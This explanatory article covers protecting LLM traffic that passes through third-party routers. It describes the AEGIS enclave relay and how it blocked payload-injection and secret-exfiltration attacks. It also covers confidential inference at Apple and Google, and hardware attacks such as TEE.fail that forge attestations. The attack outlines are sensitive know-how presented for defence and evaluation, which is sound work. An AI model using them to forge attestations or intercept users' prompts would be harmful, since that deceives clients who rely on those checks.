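Xie and colleagues tried the four attacks from the study of 428 routers: payload injection, its two harder-to-detect variants and secret exfiltration. All four succeeded on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. They also tried to misuse the channel between the operator's software and the enclave, for example by naming an unknown provider or redirecting a request to an attacker's server. The enclave refused the unknown provider and did not follow the redirect. Traffic recorded from the host's network connection contained no readable prompt or response.

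Clients of AEGIS have to trust 851 lines of relay code. A broader count, using the same method for both systems, gives 1,236 lines for AEGIS and 10,434 for OpenGradient's gateway. Much of the difference is because OpenGradient's enclave also selects providers, handles payments and transforms messages. Neither AEGIS figure includes the enclave toolkit, the base system image or the build tools, so a developer who reads all 851 lines still relies on other people to have checked the rest.

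To test whether coding agents could review the relay code, the researchers planted ten faults in it. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Codex missed a mismatch between a destination's host and path, and a fault that let the operator control the model name in a request. Neither agent raised a false alarm on the clean code.

This is encouraging, but ten faults are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably. An agent that catches 74% of such faults would still find all ten about one time in 20. A malicious operator would also try to hide a fault more carefully than researchers setting a test, and would need only one to go undetected.

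AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code running outside an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounts for about 2. Opening a verified session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay grew with the size of the request, to 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 milliseconds for four megabytes. The increase will most affect coding agents that resend a long history, but the model calls themselves took about a second in the tests. All 300 test requests to three real provider services succeeded.

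### The confidentiality bound

Xie and colleagues define confidentiality through a guessing game. The operator chooses two requests, the client secretly sends one of them at random, and the operator tries to tell which. A blind guess is right half the time. The operator's advantage, Adv<sub>conf</sub>, is the difference between the actual success rate and one half. The researchers prove that

Adv<sub>conf</sub> ≤ Adv<sub>memory</sub> + Adv<sub>execution</sub> + Adv<sub>attestation</sub> + Adv<sub>client</sub> + Adv<sub>provider</sub>

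Each term on the right measures how well an attacker could break one component:

- **Memory:** reading the enclave's secrets
- **Execution:** making the enclave depart from its program
- **Attestation:** forging an attestation
- **Client:** breaking the encrypted connection between client and enclave
- **Provider:** breaking the one between enclave and provider

If every term were at most one in a billion, the operator would guess correctly with probability at most 1/2 plus five in a billion. If an attacker can reliably forge attestations, the term for forged attestations rises to about 1, and the bound guarantees nothing.

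The proof also assumes that the relay code doesn't leak the text, for instance through an error message. The evidence for this is the code audit and a set of tests. The researchers leave a full machine-checked proof to future work.

### What AEGIS leaves exposed

The guessing game allows only pairs of requests that look the same from outside. A real operator can distinguish many requests by what AEGIS leaves visible:

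- the lengths of the request and response
- their timing and the rhythm of the stream
- errors, interruptions and retries
- the customer's router key
- the provider and the account used there
- the number of tokens

This is enough for the operator to attempt the same traffic analysis as a network observer. The operator is better placed to do it because it sees every customer's traffic and can send known prompts through the same accounts to collect training examples. The enclave also repackages the stream, which removes any padding the provider adds at the transport level. Padding inside the message body, such as OpenAI's "obfuscation" field, should survive because the enclave doesn't alter the body.

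The operator still owns the account at the provider. If the provider stores past responses there, the operator may be able to read them without accessing the enclave. A client who worries about this needs a provider setting that turns storage off and some way to know that the operator has used it.

AEGIS assumes that the provider, meaning whatever server is at the fixed address, is honest. If that server substitutes a weaker model or returns a malicious tool call, the enclave will deliver the result unchanged. One of the three services tested was OpenRouter, which is itself a router, so AEGIS protected those requests only as far as OpenRouter.

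### Models in attested hardware

A provider can extend the protection by running the model in attested hardware, which is called confidential inference. Apple introduced its version, PCC, in 2024 to handle Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the user's device. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, not even Apple can read the data that users send. The device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in a public log can decrypt it. As in AEGIS, this check happens before the request is sent. Servers keep no user data after a request, and only approved fields from their logs can leave the machine.

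PCC originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, for complex reasoning and agents that use tools. The new servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Intel's TDX protects a whole virtual machine instead of a single program, and NVIDIA's equivalent extends the protection to the GPU.

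Besides using these technologies, Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of the Google machines in the system. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must rely on at least two independent vendors. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, even though Google owns the building. When it announced the expansion, Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

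Google runs a similar service, Private AI Compute, for its own assistants. When the service launched in November 2025, Google relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and said it planned deeper independent verification. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) quotes the auditor, NCC Group, as saying that user data was well protected from outsiders "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". This helps protect the data from a dishonest employee, but it is weaker than Apple's stated goal of keeping the data even from Apple.

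In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a persistent memory available across a user's devices. The machine's operator could give the enclave an old copy of its stored data, so the enclave needs a way to recognize the newest copy. AEGIS and PCC avoid this problem by keeping nothing between requests.

Businesses can also build such services themselves. Google Cloud offers client software that verifies a server's attestation before it sends an encrypted prompt. Smaller companies, including Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems, sell access to models that already run in attested hardware. Xie and colleagues point out that customers of these companies can use only the models the companies host, whereas AEGIS can relay requests to the developer's usual provider.

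Attestation could also help customers detect model substitution. If the measurement covers the model's weights, a customer can check that the service is running the same weights as yesterday, or the published weights of an open model. This check would not detect a backdoor in those weights.

### What outsiders can check

Apple publishes PCC's software and gives researchers a virtual copy of a server to test, so that outsiders can find flaws. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that a researcher at the security company Sentry found in the code that sets up a PCC server (CVE-2026-20685). In the virtual copy, the researcher used the flaw to write files with full administrative rights and send some of the server's data to an outside machine. An attacker would first have needed a way to supply the server's configuration. Apple paid a $150,000 reward for the discovery.

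The flaw was in software that Apple had published and approved, so attestation alone would not have exposed it. An outsider was able to find it because Apple had published the software.

Audits provide a different kind of check. Ernst & Young examined the controls over the system that prepares PCC servers, and Apple (2026) published the report, which covers the year to April 2026. Auditors can see internal procedures that the public can't, but customers have to take their word for it, whereas the published software lets customers repeat at least part of the check themselves.

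### The cost on GPUs

Protecting a model slows it only slightly, at least on the hardware tested so far. In a 2024 benchmark of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, researchers at Phala and other companies found that typical LLM requests took less than 7% longer with the protection on. The difference almost disappeared with large models and long prompts. The GPU works at nearly full speed on data in its own memory, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data that moves between the processor and the GPU. A larger model does more calculation for each byte moved, so encryption adds a smaller share of the total time.

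Phala sells attested hosting, so it benefits from a low figure, but the explanation makes the result plausible. Apple's and Google's announcements give no figure for the newer Blackwell GPUs in PCC.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent, its model and its applications into separate protected virtual machines on one small device, which added less than 5.15% to the running time. The figure is only a rough guide, because no chip with Arm's protection was on sale and the tests used a prototype board that imitates it.

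### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 three groups of attacks showed that a person with access to a server's memory slots could defeat this protection cheaply. The attacker inserts a small circuit board (an interposer) between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM uses the board to make protected memory reachable through a second address. WireTap uses it only to observe the encrypted data as it passes. According to *TEE.fail* (2025), both attacks were specific to one older generation of Intel server processors, with DDR4 memory.

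*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), published that October, extended the second method to current servers with DDR5 memory. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, so an attacker who can't decrypt the data can still recognize repeated values. The researchers worked out the secret signing key by watching which values the processor fetched while it signed an attestation.

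With that key they could sign a false attestation for any program, including one that ran outside an enclave. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. In one demonstration, an LLM application passed both checks while running with no protection, so the operator could have read the text of a client that had verified both attestations before sending it.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, later extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software, without physical access to the machine. The attacker needs full control of the host, including the ability to replace its firmware, which a malicious operator normally has.

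AMD derives each chip's signing key from this root secret and the firmware version. In simplified form, with *H* as a one-way hash function:

seed for version *v* = *H* applied 255 − *v* times to the root secret

Someone who steals the seed for firmware version 5 can hash it to get version 4's, but can't reverse the hash to get version 6's. A flaw in old firmware should therefore not let an attacker pose as a machine with the latest update. But an attacker who has the root secret can calculate the seed for every version and forge an attestation for any of them. Shen and Qin demonstrated this only on Milan, the first generation with this protection, so a client can avoid the problem by refusing attestations from those chips.

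| Attack | Access needed | Hardware affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Battering RAM** (2025) | Memory slots | Servers with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
| **WireTap** (2025) | Memory slots | Intel servers with DDR4 | Secrets recovered from encrypted memory |
| **TEE.fail** (2025) | Memory slots and the operating system | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | On Intel, forged attestations; on AMD, keys taken from a protected virtual machine |
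| **Shen and Qin** (2026) | The host's software and firmware | AMD EPYC Milan | Forged attestations for any firmware version |

### How the vendors replied

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to prevent physical attacks like TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. After Shen and Qin reported the first part of their software attack in January 2026, AMD acknowledged it and issued a security brief in May.

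The vendors' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre whose owner doesn't want to attack its customers. It offers little reassurance to customers of an unknown relay, who would want an enclave because they don't trust the operator. An operator who owns the server can take as long as they need to open it.

One answer is to check where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a protected virtual machine is running in a known data centre. Intel suggests that owners identify the machines they control, so that customers can judge how well those machines are guarded. Apple's hardware ledger serves a similar purpose. Apple also uses a second root of trust, so a stolen Intel key should not be enough to impersonate a PCC server.

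### Who has to be trusted instead

Attested hardware reduces what a developer has to trust the operator with, but adds to what other parties must do correctly:

| Party | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| **Chip maker** | Keep the isolation sound and the signing keys secret |
| **Code author and reviewers** | Make sure the measured program doesn't leak or alter the text |
| **Whoever guards the machine** | Keep attackers away from its memory slots |
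| **Provider outside the enclave** | Return the output of the model it names |

One company may fill several of these roles. AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so Amazon both supplies the root of trust and controls physical access to the servers. The router's operator only rents the machine, so it can't insert an interposer. A developer who would otherwise use an anonymous reseller gains a great deal by trusting Amazon instead. A company that already runs its own gateway gains less, but the enclave would still stop an intruder with administrative rights on the gateway machine from reading or rewriting conversations.

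The operator still decides whether to install AEGIS. An operator who profits from selling customers' conversations has no reason to install it, and one who installs it can still refuse or delay requests. Developers can pressure operators by refusing to send anything to a router that can't produce an attestation, if they have another way to reach the model.
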